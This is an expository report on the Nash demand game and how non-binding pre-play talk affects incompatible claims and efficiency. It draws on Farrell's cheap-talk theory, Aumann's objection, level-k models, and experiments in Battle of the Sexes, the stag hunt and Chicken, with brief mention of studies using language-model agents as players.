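# Talking before simultaneous demands: when communication prevents incompatible claims and when it hardens them

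## The demand game and what talking beforehand can change

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in which two players simultaneously claim shares of a fixed sum. If the claims fit within the sum, each player receives what they claimed. If the claims exceed the sum, both players get a fallback payoff, which in many versions is zero. Economists use the game to study how people divide something when asking for too much can leave everyone without a deal, and some experimenters let the players exchange messages before making their claims. The messages are not binding, but they can change what the players claim, sometimes by helping them settle on a division and sometimes by encouraging one of them to hold firm.

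The Nash demand game is named after the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, laid out two approaches to a theory of bargaining. One starts from axioms, general properties that a solution should have, and deduces that only one outcome satisfies them. The other models the negotiation itself as a noncooperative game, in which each player chooses alone and no outside authority enforces promises. The demand game, which Nash published in 1953, came out of the second approach. When the players have private information about what a deal is worth to them, economists call much the same game a sealed-bid double auction.

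### The rule and its equilibria

Player 1 demands x and Player 2 demands y from a sum of 100. If x + y is at most 100, each player gets their demand. Otherwise both get zero.

An equilibrium is a pair of demands from which neither player could gain by changing their own demand alone. Suppose Player 1 demands 70 and Player 2 demands 30. If Player 1 raises their demand to 71, the demands exceed 100 and Player 1 gets nothing. If Player 1 lowers it to 69, they get only 69. The same reasoning applies to Player 2, and to any other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. The game therefore has a continuum of equilibria, as Connell and Rasmusen point out in *Splitting a Pie*. If both players demand 100, both get nothing, but this is also an equilibrium because no positive demand is compatible with the other's 100. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note in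 *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that all the inefficient equilibria end in disagreement like this.

A fallback above zero rules out some exact divisions. If Player 1 gets 30 whenever the demands clash, Player 1 has no reason to settle for 20, so only the exact divisions that give Player 1 at least 30 remain, and there are still many of these.

Two players can understand the rules, know each other's payoffs, and still not know what number to write down. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty, which *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) defines as uncertainty about the purposeful behavior of the other players. A division is a focal point if it stands out to both players, so that each expects the other to choose it. An equal split is the natural candidate when the players are in identical positions, but it is less clear what stands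 out when one of them has a better fallback.

Nash tried to remove the indeterminacy by supposing that neither player knows exactly how much there is to divide. Let p be the probability that the two demands, x and y, fit within the sum. If both fallbacks are zero, Player 1 chooses x to maximize x·p. At the best x, the gain from asking for slightly more exactly offsets the extra risk, so p + x·p′ = 0, where p′ is the (negative) rate at which p changes as the total demand rises. Player 2's condition is p + y·p′ = 0. Both can hold only if x = y, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach 50 each. If Player 1's fallback is 30 and Player 2's is zero, the same steps give x − 30 = y, and the demands approach 65 and 35. These calculations assume that players care only about their average winnings. Binmore and colleagues sketch the general proof that the demands converge on the Nash bargaining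 solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their fallbacks.

Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2018), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game*, reach the same division by a different method. They represent each player's doubt about the other's demand as a probability distribution and let that doubt shrink to zero. The result is the Nash bargaining solution if both players are equally unsure; otherwise, the less uncertain player gets the bigger share. This suggests that a message that removed more doubt for one player than for the other could shift the division as well as prevent incompatible demands.

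These are arguments about where very rational players ought to end up, and real players can miss.

### A worked example with two possible demands

If each player can demand only 60 or 40, there are two exact divisions, and each player prefers the one that gives them 60. Strangers in identical positions who cannot talk have no way to decide who gets 60, so the natural prediction is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomize with the same probabilities.

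Those probabilities follow from what each demand earns. A player who demands 40 always gets 40, since 40 is compatible with either 40 or 60. A player who demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, and zero otherwise. Randomizing makes sense only if the two demands earn the same on average, so the other player must demand 40 with probability 40/60, or 2/3. Each player therefore demands 60 with probability 1/3.

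| Demands | Probability | Total paid out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 1/9 | 0 | Incompatible demands |
| 60 and 40, either way round | 4/9 | 100 | Exact division |
| 40 and 40 | 4/9 | 80 | 20 left unclaimed |

On average the pair receives 80, or 40 each, which is what a player could have had by demanding 40 every time. In equilibrium, the risk of a clash cancels out the gain from sometimes getting 60. Of the 20 lost on average, about 11 come from clashes and about 9 from pairs in which both players asked for too little.

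A bigger gap between the two demands makes clashes more common and lowers the average payoff. By the same calculation, if the only options are 80 and 20, each player demands 80 three quarters of the time. Their demands then clash in 9 of 16 games, and each player averages 20.

The 60/40 equilibrium holds even if players can demand amounts in between. Against an opponent who mixes this way, a demand of 50 succeeds two thirds of the time and earns about 33 on average, which is less than 40. Connell and Rasmusen also solve for equilibria in which players spread their demands over a whole interval. If the interval runs from 40 to 60, each player again demands 40 with probability 2/3 and spreads the remaining third over the numbers above it, with more weight toward the top. Average earnings are again 40 each. Their formulas imply that demands clash in only about 7 percent of games, but nearly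 every agreement leaves part of the 100 unclaimed. Players who don't talk beforehand therefore lose an average of 20 of the 100 between them in both equilibria, but less of that loss comes from clashes in the second.

Announcing a demand beforehand changes the odds in the 60/40 game. Experimenters measure any such change against the game without talk, described next, which they call the no-talk baseline.

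### Three failures and two measures

Pairs can fall short of the full sum in three ways. They can make incompatible demands, which are simultaneous claims that together exceed what is available. They can under-demand, leaving part of the sum unclaimed. In versions with an outside option, a payoff that a player can take instead of bargaining, a player can also opt out. Incompatible demands and opting out both end in an impasse, an outcome with no division. Players who make incompatible demands both wanted a deal but misjudged each other, while a player who opts out has decided that the deal on offer, or the risk of not getting it, is worse than walking away.

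The agreement rate is the share of pairs whose demands fit within the sum. Efficiency is the total the two players receive, divided by the most they could have received together. Groups with the same agreement rate can differ widely in efficiency. Suppose there are two groups of 100 pairs, each pair has 100 to divide, and 10 pairs in each group clash. In the first group, the other 90 pairs divide the 100 exactly. In the second, both players in the other 90 pairs ask for 40. Both groups have an agreement rate of 90 percent, but efficiency is 90 percent in the first and 72 percent in the second.

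Opting out further complicates the agreement rate. If Player 1 takes an outside option of 30 and Player 2 gets nothing, the pair has failed to agree, but it has 30 in total, while a pair that clashed has zero. An analyst who counts only the pairs that made demands will report a higher agreement rate from identical behavior. Talk can also reduce clashes by scaring people into small demands, which looks like success on the agreement rate but much less so on efficiency. Neither measure shows who got what, since 50–50 and 99–1 are both perfectly efficient agreements, so a study of bargaining power has to report the division as well.

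Whether players lose anything by demanding too little depends on the sharing rule, and Connell and Rasmusen compare three. Suppose two players dividing 100 ask for 20 and 30. Under "take what you bid", the rule used in this report, they get 20 and 30 and lose the other 50. Under "split the difference", which Connell and Rasmusen attribute to Nash, they divide the leftover 50 equally and get 45 and 55. Under proportional sharing, they get 40 and 60. Connell and Rasmusen prefer proportional sharing and find it strange for a successful negotiation to end with part of the pie going to neither side. Their objection is fair if the game is meant to represent negotiation, but "take what you bid" is useful in experiments because it lets researchers measure the loss from excessive caution.

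### Between silence and a contract

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and doesn't change the players' available choices or payoffs. Agranov gives nearly this definition in *Communication in Games*, and Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that nobody can verify it. Farrell's main case was firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, but he noted that the analysis applies equally to bargaining in which both sides know all the payoffs. Talk is one-way when only one player can send messages and two-way when both can.

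Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, complained that other economists sometimes assumed communication would lead players to efficient outcomes and at other times assumed nobody would believe it. They thought both views were wrong. Theory cannot settle in general whether talking helps, partly because every game with cheap talk also has what Agranov calls babbling equilibria, in which players ignore the messages and play as if nobody had spoken. Allowing talk can add new equilibrium outcomes but never removes the old ones, so two people can in principle talk beforehand and still make incompatible demands.

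Communication before a demand game can range from cheap talk, which commits neither player, to a binding agreement, which fixes the division once both accept it. Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011), in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, compared the two in a demand game where one player had an outside option. In the chat treatment, players could send cheap-talk messages before making their demands. In the contracts treatment, they could also propose and accept binding contracts. The design separates two kinds of strategic uncertainty. Chat lowers what they call the coordination type, roughly the doubt about which division the other player has in mind. Contracts lower the rationality type, roughly the doubt about whether the other player will act sensibly on it. They found improvements when chat was added to the basic game and again when contracts were added, including less opting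 out and less under-demanding.

Bargaining with binding offers differs from talking and then making simultaneous demands. In the standard model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If a player accepts the other's proposal, the game ends. A player who refuses makes the next proposal after a costly delay. Because only one proposal is on the table at a time and it divides the whole sum, the players cannot make incompatible demands or accidentally leave part of the sum unclaimed.

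Also, if each round of delay shrinks the value of the deal to 90 percent of what it was, the model that Binmore and colleagues review has a single equilibrium, in which the first proposer gets about 53 of the 100 and the other player accepts at once. If the players are very patient and the sum divides only into whole cents, many divisions are possible again. Outside options matter less, too. An option worth 30 to Player 1 changes nothing here because Player 1 already expects more than 30 from staying, whereas in the blurred demand game a fallback of 30 moved the division to 65 and 35.

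In the demand game with a message stage, agreements are not binding. Suppose two players exchange messages and both say they will ask for 50. Each then enters a number privately, and only those numbers determine the payoffs. Either player can enter 55, though this would be foolish if the other enters 50, since the claims would be incompatible. But a player who suspects the other of planning to enter 55 might enter 45 to be safe, and if the other enters 50 after all, the pair leaves money unclaimed. Making the demand one announced or agreed to is called follow-through, and much of the effect of talk depends on whether players expect it of each other.

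The timing of messages matters as well, since a player who writes second can respond to the first message. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) prevents this by holding back the first message until both are ready, then showing both before either player acts. It studies repeated games with two choices per player rather than demand games. In a comparison treatment, players see only the game and the history of play.

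### What talk can do

The players in that study are language-model agents, large language models that take the place of people. Each agent receives the rules as text, writes a message, reads its counterpart's, and returns a choice, and a program then calculates the payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on the demand game described here, with 100 tokens to divide and zero for both players if their demands totaled more than 100. It tested cheap talk in a separate game, in which one player sent a message and the other chose an action.

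Talking before making demands can help players settle on a division. If one player proposes 60–40 and the other agrees, both have a reason to expect that equilibrium rather than any of the others. Talking can also reveal information, such as that a player has a good offer elsewhere, although a player with a poor offer has an incentive to claim the same.

A player can also use a message to try to commit, for example by declaring that they will not go below 60. Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that limits a player's later choices in a way the player cannot undo. By that standard, cheap talk alone never commits anyone. Something else, such as a reputation or a penalty, has to leave the player worse off for backing down. Talk can also anchor the negotiation, because an early number can pull later proposals and the final terms toward it. A player who opens by suggesting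 70 may therefore get more than one who opens with 55, even if nobody agrees to either figure.

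## How a non-binding announcement can settle who gets what

An announcement that binds nobody can still change what the listener expects. Suppose two players are dividing 100. A player who hears "I will ask for 60" and believes it does best to ask for 40. The speaker, expecting 40, then does best to ask for 60, as announced. Farrell modeled this reasoning in 1987. In his model, two players simultaneously announce what they plan to do. If the announcements form an equilibrium, each player expects the other to follow through, and so both do. Otherwise, the players ignore the announcements and play as they would have without talking.

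Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, gives the payoffs in Farrell's market-entry game. A firm that enters alone earns M, a firm that stays out while the other enters earns B, and firms that both enter lose L each. If both stay out, both get zero. When one firm announces "In" and the other "Out", everyone knows who will enter. When both announce "In", they go back to entering at random, which is bad for both, so a firm that expects its rival to announce "In" has a reason to announce "Out". Rasmusen calls it crucial that B is above zero, meaning that a firm would rather its rival enter than the market stay empty. The demand game differs importantly in lacking a feature like this.

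Farrell's rule sets aside the babbling equilibria, in which players ignore all messages. Farrell and Rabin defend the rule by arguing that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. They propose two tests. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests. A promise to work hard in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by slacking no matter what the other does, fails both.

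### Battle of the Sexes, step by step

In the game economists call Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Suppose each gets 3 for meeting at their own favorite place, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 if they end up apart. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) uses these payoffs to explain Farrell's model.

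Without talk, each player goes to their own favorite with probability p. Going there earns 3 if the other gives way, which averages 3(1 − p). Giving way earns 1 if the other doesn't, which averages p. Players are willing to randomize only if these averages are equal, so p = 3/4. They meet only if exactly one of them gives way, which has probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 37.5 percent. Each earns 0.75 on average.

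With one round of simultaneous announcements before play, each player announces their own favorite with probability q. If one player insists on their favorite and the other concedes, they meet as announced. If both insist or both concede, they play as they would without talk, which is worth 0.75 to each.

- Insisting earns 0.75 against a player who insists and 3 against one who concedes, or 0.75q + 3(1 − q) on average.
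- Conceding earns 1 against a player who insists and 0.75 against one who concedes, or q + 0.75(1 − q) on average.

Setting these equal gives 2.25 = 2.5q, so q = 0.9. The announcements fit together with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. In the other 82 percent of cases, the players still coordinate 37.5 percent of the time. This adds 30.75 points, so they coordinate 48.75 percent of the time overall. Average earnings rise to 0.975 each.

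Adding a second round changes only the fallback for players who fail to agree in the first, which is now worth 0.975. If the fallback is worth v, each player insists with probability q = (3 − v)/(4 − 2v) and gets an average payoff of v + q(1 − v).

| Rounds of announcements | Probability of insisting in the first round | Players meet | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.5% | 0.75 |
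| One | 0.900 | 48.75% | 0.975 |
| Two | 0.988 | 49.98% | 0.9997 |
| Limit | 1 | 50% | 1 |

Extra rounds help less and less because each one reduces the loss from failing to agree in the current round. A player facing someone who insists gains 1 − v by conceding, and this gain shrinks toward zero as v approaches 1. Both players therefore hold out in the early rounds and mostly settle near the end.

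The more the players disagree, the less often talk can get them to coordinate. If meeting gives one player a and the other b, with a the larger, long conversations bring each player's average payoff up to b, and the players meet with probability 2b/(a + b). With payoffs of 2.1 and 1.9, they would meet 95 percent of the time. Farrell concluded that cheap talk cannot produce complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

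### Rabin's floor

The payoff of 1 in the last row of the table is also what each player would get by giving in from the start. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, found that the payoff from giving in is a minimum far more generally. He rejected the strong versions of two common beliefs about communication, that it leads players to an equilibrium and that it leads them to an efficient one. But he showed that if players talk for long enough and then play an equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in the efficient equilibrium they like least. Farrell and Rabin explain that the worst a player can do is give up and tell the other to choose.

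Talk could in principle do much better than this floor in Battle of the Sexes. Farrell and Rabin describe how the players could toss a coin by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same time. If the words match, they go to one player's favorite, and if not, to the other's. They always meet, and the arrangement is fair because neither player can bias the result when the other picks at random. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this unprompted, and expect each player to argue for their own favorite instead. They note that when it is unclear who is in charge, a rigid social convention may serve the pair better than talking.

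In Jamison's model, players can send unlimited messages, and their beliefs about each other build up from the messages they find credible. Meaningful communication then leads to an equilibrium, and to an efficient one if the players also choose their messages optimally. In Battle of the Sexes, efficiency means the players always meet, whereas Farrell's limit is 50 percent. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how listeners treat conflicting announcements.

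### The 60/40 demand game

In the demand game with only two possible claims, 60 and 40, the mixed equilibrium without talk gives each player 40 on average. Under Farrell's rule, if one player announces 60 and the other announces 40, they then make those claims. After any other pair of announcements, they play the mixed equilibrium.

If one player announces 40 and the other 60, the division is settled and each gets the amount they announced. If both announce the same amount, they play the game without talk, which is worth 40 to each. Announcing 60 is therefore never worse than announcing 40, and it is better whenever the other player might announce 40. In the symmetric equilibrium both players always announce 60, then make their demands as if they had said nothing, and still lose an average of 20 of the 100 between them. Adding more rounds of announcements changes nothing, because the game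 without talk is still worth 40 to each player.

Talk helped in Battle of the Sexes because conceding was risky. If both players gave way, they got nothing, so it was useful to hear the other's plan. In the demand game, a player who asks for 40 gets it whatever the other does, and so doesn't need an announcement to secure it. Rasmusen's remark about the entry game concerns the same feature. If B were zero, a firm that stayed out would get zero whatever its rival did, and by the same reasoning both firms would always announce "In".

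Farrell extends his analysis to bargaining, and the extension holds when the payoffs resemble those of Battle of the Sexes. But his result depends on players being penalized when both make cautious demands, and a "take what you bid" rule removes that penalty.

#### Allowing 50

Suppose the players can also announce and demand 50, and that they still expect to play the 60/40 mixture if their announcements don't fit together. They can now also settle the division by both announcing 50. Announcing 50 earns 50 if the other player does the same and 40 otherwise, so it never earns less than announcing 40. Announcing 60 earns more than announcing 50 against a player who announces 40, but nobody has a reason to announce 40, since it never earns more than 40 and both alternatives sometimes do. Once players rule out announcing 40, announcing 60 always leads to the fallback, which is worth 40, while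 announcing 50 might earn 50.

Both players announcing 60 remains an equilibrium, because a player who switches to 50 alone gains nothing. But it is fragile, since any chance that the other will announce 50 makes switching worthwhile. Both players announcing 50 is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone earns 40 instead of 50. If both announce 50, talk raises their joint earnings from 80 to 100.

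Two players who both thought of 50 could have demanded it without talking. Talk helps here only if they would otherwise have played the 60/40 mixture. The announcement then shows each player that the other also sees the equal split as the natural one.

The theory is weaker when the game allows every division. Because 100–0 is then an equilibrium, the equilibrium a player likes least gives them nothing, and Rabin's floor falls to zero. Rabin's earlier model let players agree on any equilibrium, but in his *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* they negotiate over only a focal set. If the players consider only 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, the floor is 40. If they consider only 50–50, it is 50. The guarantee therefore depends on which divisions both players think are worth discussing.

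#### Letting one side speak

If only one player can make an announcement, no other announcement can contradict it. Under Farrell's rule, the speaker in the 60/40 game announces 60, the listener asks for 40, and the pair receives the full 100. In Battle of the Sexes, the players always meet at the speaker's favorite place. One-way talk is therefore fully efficient in both games, and the speaker gets the better outcome. If every division were available, the speaker could announce 99 and the listener would settle for 1 under the rule, though many real listeners would presumably rather get nothing.

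### Aumann's objection

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an announcement can satisfy Farrell's logic and still give the listener no information. In his example, a version of the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt hare, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the one hunting stag gets 0 and the one hunting hare gets 8.

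Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, so the message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, meaning that if the listener believes it, the speaker does best to carry it out. But a speaker who secretly plans to hunt hare also wants to be believed, because the speaker's payoff rises from 7 to 8 if the listener hunts stag. Both kinds of speaker would therefore send the same message, and Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information about what the players will do.

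*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes Farrell's 1988 reply to Aumann. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player has already chosen a move when picking the message, but thought matters were "rather unclear" if the player chooses the message first. A speaker who hasn't yet decided and persuades the listener to hunt stag then does best by hunting stag too. Farrell and Rabin later acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would help a good deal in getting both players to hunt stag.

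Whether the objection applies to the demand game depends on the sharing rule. Under "take what you bid", a player who plans to ask for 40 gets 40 whatever the other believes, so they gain nothing by pretending to want 60. A player who plans to ask for 60 wants the other to know it. Under "split the difference", two players who both ask for 40 get 50 each, so a player who plans to ask for 40 would like the other to expect 60 and ask for only 40. An announcement of 60 would then help a player whether they planned to ask for 40 or 60, and a listener would have Aumann's reason to doubt it.

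### Charness's test

Charness tested the objection and Farrell's reply together, with 162 participants at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Each participant attended one session of ten rounds, with a random partner and role each round, and never learned whom they were playing. In the main treatment, the sender marked A or B on a paper form that read "I intend to play". The experimenters passed the form to the receiver, and then both players chose.

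B was the risky choice, like hunting stag. Each player got 90 if both chose B and 70 if both chose A. If they chose differently, the player who chose A got 80 and the player who chose B got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. B was worth choosing only if a player put the chance that the other would choose B at two thirds or more when that lowest payoff was 50, and at seven eighths or more when it was 0.

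| Treatment | Share of B moves | Both chose B |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 35% | 19% |
| Message first, then move | 91% | 86% |
| Move first, then message "B" | 52% | 46% |

The last row counts only cases in which the sender announced B. In the message-first treatment, senders did so in 315 of 330 pairings, and 94 percent of both those senders and their receivers then chose B. The results barely changed across the three versions, although the penalty for misplaced trust was much larger in the third than in the first.

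When everyone knew that the sender had already chosen a move, results varied widely across groups, and Charness could not distinguish them statistically from play without messages. This supports Farrell's distinction. But the two treatments also differed in wording. The form in the move-first treatment read "I indicate that my play is", and people may take a report of a past choice as less of a promise than a statement of intent, so part of the gap could come from the phrasing.

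Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with messages, to check whether people feel bound by what they write. Senders announced the cooperative move 80 percent of the time, yet 90 percent of all moves were defections. Messages did work in the stag hunt, where a sender had a selfish reason to follow through if the receiver believed the message.

Two-way messages have worked less well in this kind of game. Charness reports that in an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, with payoffs that also raise Aumann's problem, players announced the risky move 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time. Without messages, they chose it 19 percent of the time.

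In *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* (2017), Vincent Crawford suggests two reasons why people depart from Aumann's prediction. First, Aumann treats players as already focused on one equilibrium, when their problem is that they don't know what the other will do. Few people would assume that a message has no effect on the other player just because the speaker might have sent it anyway. Second, Aumann limits players to a short list of statements of intent, whereas real people can discuss the risk and explain why they are willing to take it.

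### Players who reason only a step or two

Farrell's calculation assumes that players randomize at exactly the right rate when talk fails. Ellingsen and Östling accept this as a rough description of Battle of the Sexes but not as a general account of how inexperienced people behave. In later work, Farrell and Rabin used a weaker assumption, that players choose only moves they can justify by some reasonable belief. Without talk, this assumption allows any move in Battle of the Sexes, so it gives no baseline for measuring the improvement from talk.

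The alternative is the level-k model, in which people reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on. Estimates from experiments usually put most people at levels 1 to 3, with level 0 mainly describing how players expect others to behave. To add communication to the model, Ellingsen and Östling assume that people prefer to tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. A level-0 player is therefore honest, so a level-1 player believes the messages they receive, and a level-2 player takes advantage of being believed.

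In the stag hunt with one speaker, a level-1 speaker expects a random response, so they choose the safer hare and honestly announce it. Speakers at level 2 and above expect the listener to believe them, so they announce stag and hunt it. Listeners match the announced choice in both cases. The model explains how talk can work despite Aumann's objection, but it predicts more announcements of hare than Charness saw, unless very few of his senders were at level 1. It also doesn't account for the order of message and move, which mattered a lot in his experiment.

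In the 60/40 demand game without talk, a level-1 player facing a random opponent earns 40 by asking for 40 and an average of 30 by asking for 60, so they ask for 40. A level-2 player expects this and asks for 60, and a level-3 player expects that and asks for 40.

When only one player can talk, a level-1 speaker announces 40 and the listener takes 60. Speakers at higher levels announce 60 and get it. The two demands always add up to 100.

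With two-way talk, a level-1 player listens, demanding 40 after hearing "60" and 60 after hearing "40". Because they can't predict their own demand, they announce either number at random. A level-2 player expects to face a listener, so they announce 60 and demand it whatever they hear. A level-3 player expects to face a level-2 player, so they announce 40 and demand 40.

Suppose the population is split equally among the three levels:

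| 60/40 demand game | Incompatible demands | Exact division | Part left unclaimed | Average total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 11% | 44% | 44% | 80 |
| Two-way talk | 14% | 72% | 14% | 83 |
| One-way talk | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Two-way talk makes clashes slightly more common here, even though it raises total earnings. Whenever two level-2 players meet, both announce 60, expect the other to back down, and clash. The gain comes from pairs who would otherwise have asked for too little. One-way talk prevents both clashes and demands that are too low. Speakers average only about 53 of the 100, because level-1 speakers offer the larger share to their listeners.

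In the 3/1 Battle of the Sexes, the same population meets 44 percent of the time without talk, 72 percent with two-way announcements and 100 percent with one speaker. Farrell's rule gives 37.5, 48.75 and 100 percent. One-way talk works best under both approaches, and it also did much better than two-way talk in experiments with people. The two approaches differ widely on how much a single two-way exchange helps.

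Ellingsen and Östling point out that a level-3 player in Battle of the Sexes would rather not talk at all, because they already expect the other player to give way. They also show that one-way talk can lower average payoffs in some games of Chicken, where the best joint outcome is for both players to be cautious. This loss can't occur in the 60/40 game, because an exact division already pays out the full amount.

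When players can demand any amount, level-k reasoning predicts that talk can cause conflict. Against an opponent who picks any number from 0 to 100 at random, a demand of x succeeds with probability (100 − x)/100, so a level-1 player asks for 50. The best response to 50 is also 50, so higher-level players ask for it too, and the pair splits the sum equally without communicating. If announcements are allowed, a level-2 player who expects to be believed announces just under 100 and demands it. That player gets nearly everything if only they can speak, but if two such players can both speak, both get nothing. The level-k calculation leaves out concern for fairness, which would change how people behave.

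Ellingsen and Östling's model allows only one round of messages. Crawford (2007), in *Let's Talk It Over*, studied Battle of the Sexes with several rounds and replaced the equilibrium assumptions of Farrell and Rabin with level-k thinking. According to Ellingsen and Östling, more rounds improve coordination, as in Farrell's result, but the size of the improvement and the reasons for it differ. Crawford says the "agreements" that players reach do not reflect a full meeting of the minds. Two players may both follow through on a 60–40 split while holding quite different beliefs about why the other is doing so.

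Most of the evidence on these models comes from experiments in which people played the same game repeatedly, while level-k is a theory of how people play the first time. Ellingsen and Östling's model also depends on the assumption of honesty, without which messages have no effect. One detail of the model fits the data they review poorly. When Burton, Loomes and Sefton asked players in a stag hunt for their complete plans, the most common by far was to announce stag and then hunt it only if the other player had announced it too. The level-k model assigns this plan to only half of the level-1 players. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects a mixture of less sophisticated opponents rather than just the level below their own. This variant assigns the plan to everyone at level 2 and above, and fits the data better.

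## What human experiments found when players could talk first

In theory, one speaker can settle a demand game by naming a division, but if both players speak, they may contradict each other and face the same coordination problem as before. Most experiments on this question gave people only two moves to choose between. Feltovich and Swierzbinski ran the closest test of the demand game itself, in which people played without talk, with chat, and with chat plus binding contracts.

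### Chat and contracts in a demand game

One of the two players in their game had an outside option. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that this option is worth 30, that there is 100 to divide, and that the players have agreed by chat to ask for 50 each. Both now know which division the other has in mind, so the chat has removed most of the coordination uncertainty. Rationality uncertainty remains, because neither can be sure that the other will really enter 50.

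The remaining doubt might lead the player with the outside option to take it. Going ahead earns them 50 if the other player follows through and nothing otherwise, so on average it beats the 30 from opting out only if they think the chance of follow-through is above 60 percent. That threshold would be about 46 percent if the chat had promised them 65, and 75 percent if it had promised them 40. An agreement that gives more to the player with the outside option can therefore survive more distrust.

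Much smaller doubts can make a player ask for less than the agreed amount. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability r that the other will enter 55 instead of the agreed 50. Entering 50 then earns 50(1 − r) on average, while entering 45 earns 45 for certain, so 45 is the better choice when r is above 10 percent. If both players enter 45, they leave 10 of the 100 unclaimed even though they had agreed to split all of it.

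A binding contract removes both temptations. The contract took effect once both players had proposed the same division, a rule also used in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018). The gap between the chat and contracts treatments therefore roughly measures how much doubt people still have after talking. The measure is rough because a proposed contract is also a very precise message, so some of the gain could come from clearer communication.

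Besides higher efficiency and less opting out and under-demanding, Feltovich and Swierzbinski found that the types of agreements differed between treatments. Their abstract does not list fewer incompatible demands among the improvements, and the improvements it does list could occur whether or not incompatible demands became rarer. The following invented figures show why, using 100 pairs who each have 100 to divide and an outside option of 30 for one player.

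| | Pairs in which a player opts out | Pairs that clash | Pairs that agree | Average total claimed when they agree | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 20 | 15 | 65 | 85 | 61% |
| Chat | 5 | 20 | 75 | 95 | 73% |

Here chat produces all three reported improvements even though clashes go up by a third. This could happen in practice because a player who opts out or asks for very little cannot cause a clash. If chat persuades these players to stay and ask for more, they also have more chances to misjudge each other. In the level-k example, two-way talk also raised both total earnings and the number of clashes. The experiment is good evidence that talk makes a demand game more efficient, but weaker evidence that it prevents incompatible demands.

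### Battle of the Sexes and Chicken

Simpler games give a clearer picture of who should do the talking. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared play without messages to play with one-way messages, a single two-way exchange and three two-way exchanges. A message could state only which move the sender planned to make. Duffy and Feltovich (2002) later used the one-way format in Chicken, a game in which each player can be cautious or bold and both do worst if both are bold. Agranov reports how often pairs landed on one of the equilibria in the two experiments:

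| Game | Who could send a message | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Nobody | 48% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both players, once | 55% |
| Battle of the Sexes | One player, chosen at random | 95% |
| Chicken | Nobody | 48% |
| Chicken | One player, chosen at random | 53% |

The 48 percent coordination rate in Battle of the Sexes without talk is about as high as one could expect. If every player insists on their own favorite with the same probability p, a pair coordinates with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. The rate would be 48 percent if 60 percent of players insisted. To do much better, the players need some way to tell themselves apart, and letting only one of them speak provides it.

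When both players could speak, there was more conflict than when only one could, and one exchange of messages raised the coordination rate by only 7 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues found that three exchanges worked better than one. Farrell's model also predicts this improvement, because each extra round gives players who made incompatible demands another chance to agree.

One-way talk leaves the listener about as well off as no talk, and the speaker gets practically all of the gain. In the earlier example, a player gets 3 for meeting at their own favorite place and 1 for meeting at the other player's. Without talk, a player who meets their partner 48 percent of the time averages 0.96. With one-way talk, 95 percent of pairs meet, and if the speaker always gets their way in those pairs, the speaker averages 2.85 and the listener 0.95. One exchange of two-way messages gives each player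 1.10 on average, so a player who knew they would be the listener would slightly prefer two-way talk, even though it is less efficient.

The speaker also had the advantage in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which a group needs one member to do a task that everyone would rather leave to someone else. Feldhaus and Stauf (2016) let one member of each three-person group announce whether they would volunteer. According to Agranov, most speakers said they wouldn't, one of the others usually stepped in, and only the speakers were better off as a result.

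#### Why talk does so little in Chicken

Duffy and Feltovich's result matters for bargaining because Chicken resembles a demand game in which a low claim is safe. The games differ in what happens when both players are cautious. In the table below, a cautious player gives way in Battle of the Sexes or asks for 40 in the 60/40 demand game. Under "split the difference", the players share any leftover money equally.

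| Game | Both cautious | One cautious, one bold | Both bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 each | 1 and 3 | 0 each |
| 60/40 game, take what you bid | 40 each | 40 and 60 | 0 each |
| 60/40 game, split the difference | 50 each | 40 and 60 | 0 each |

A cautious player needs the other to be bold in Battle of the Sexes, but in Chicken would prefer the other to be cautious too, as in the bottom row. The ordinary 60/40 game is exactly on the border between the two, because a player who asks for 40 gets 40 whether the other is bold or cautious.

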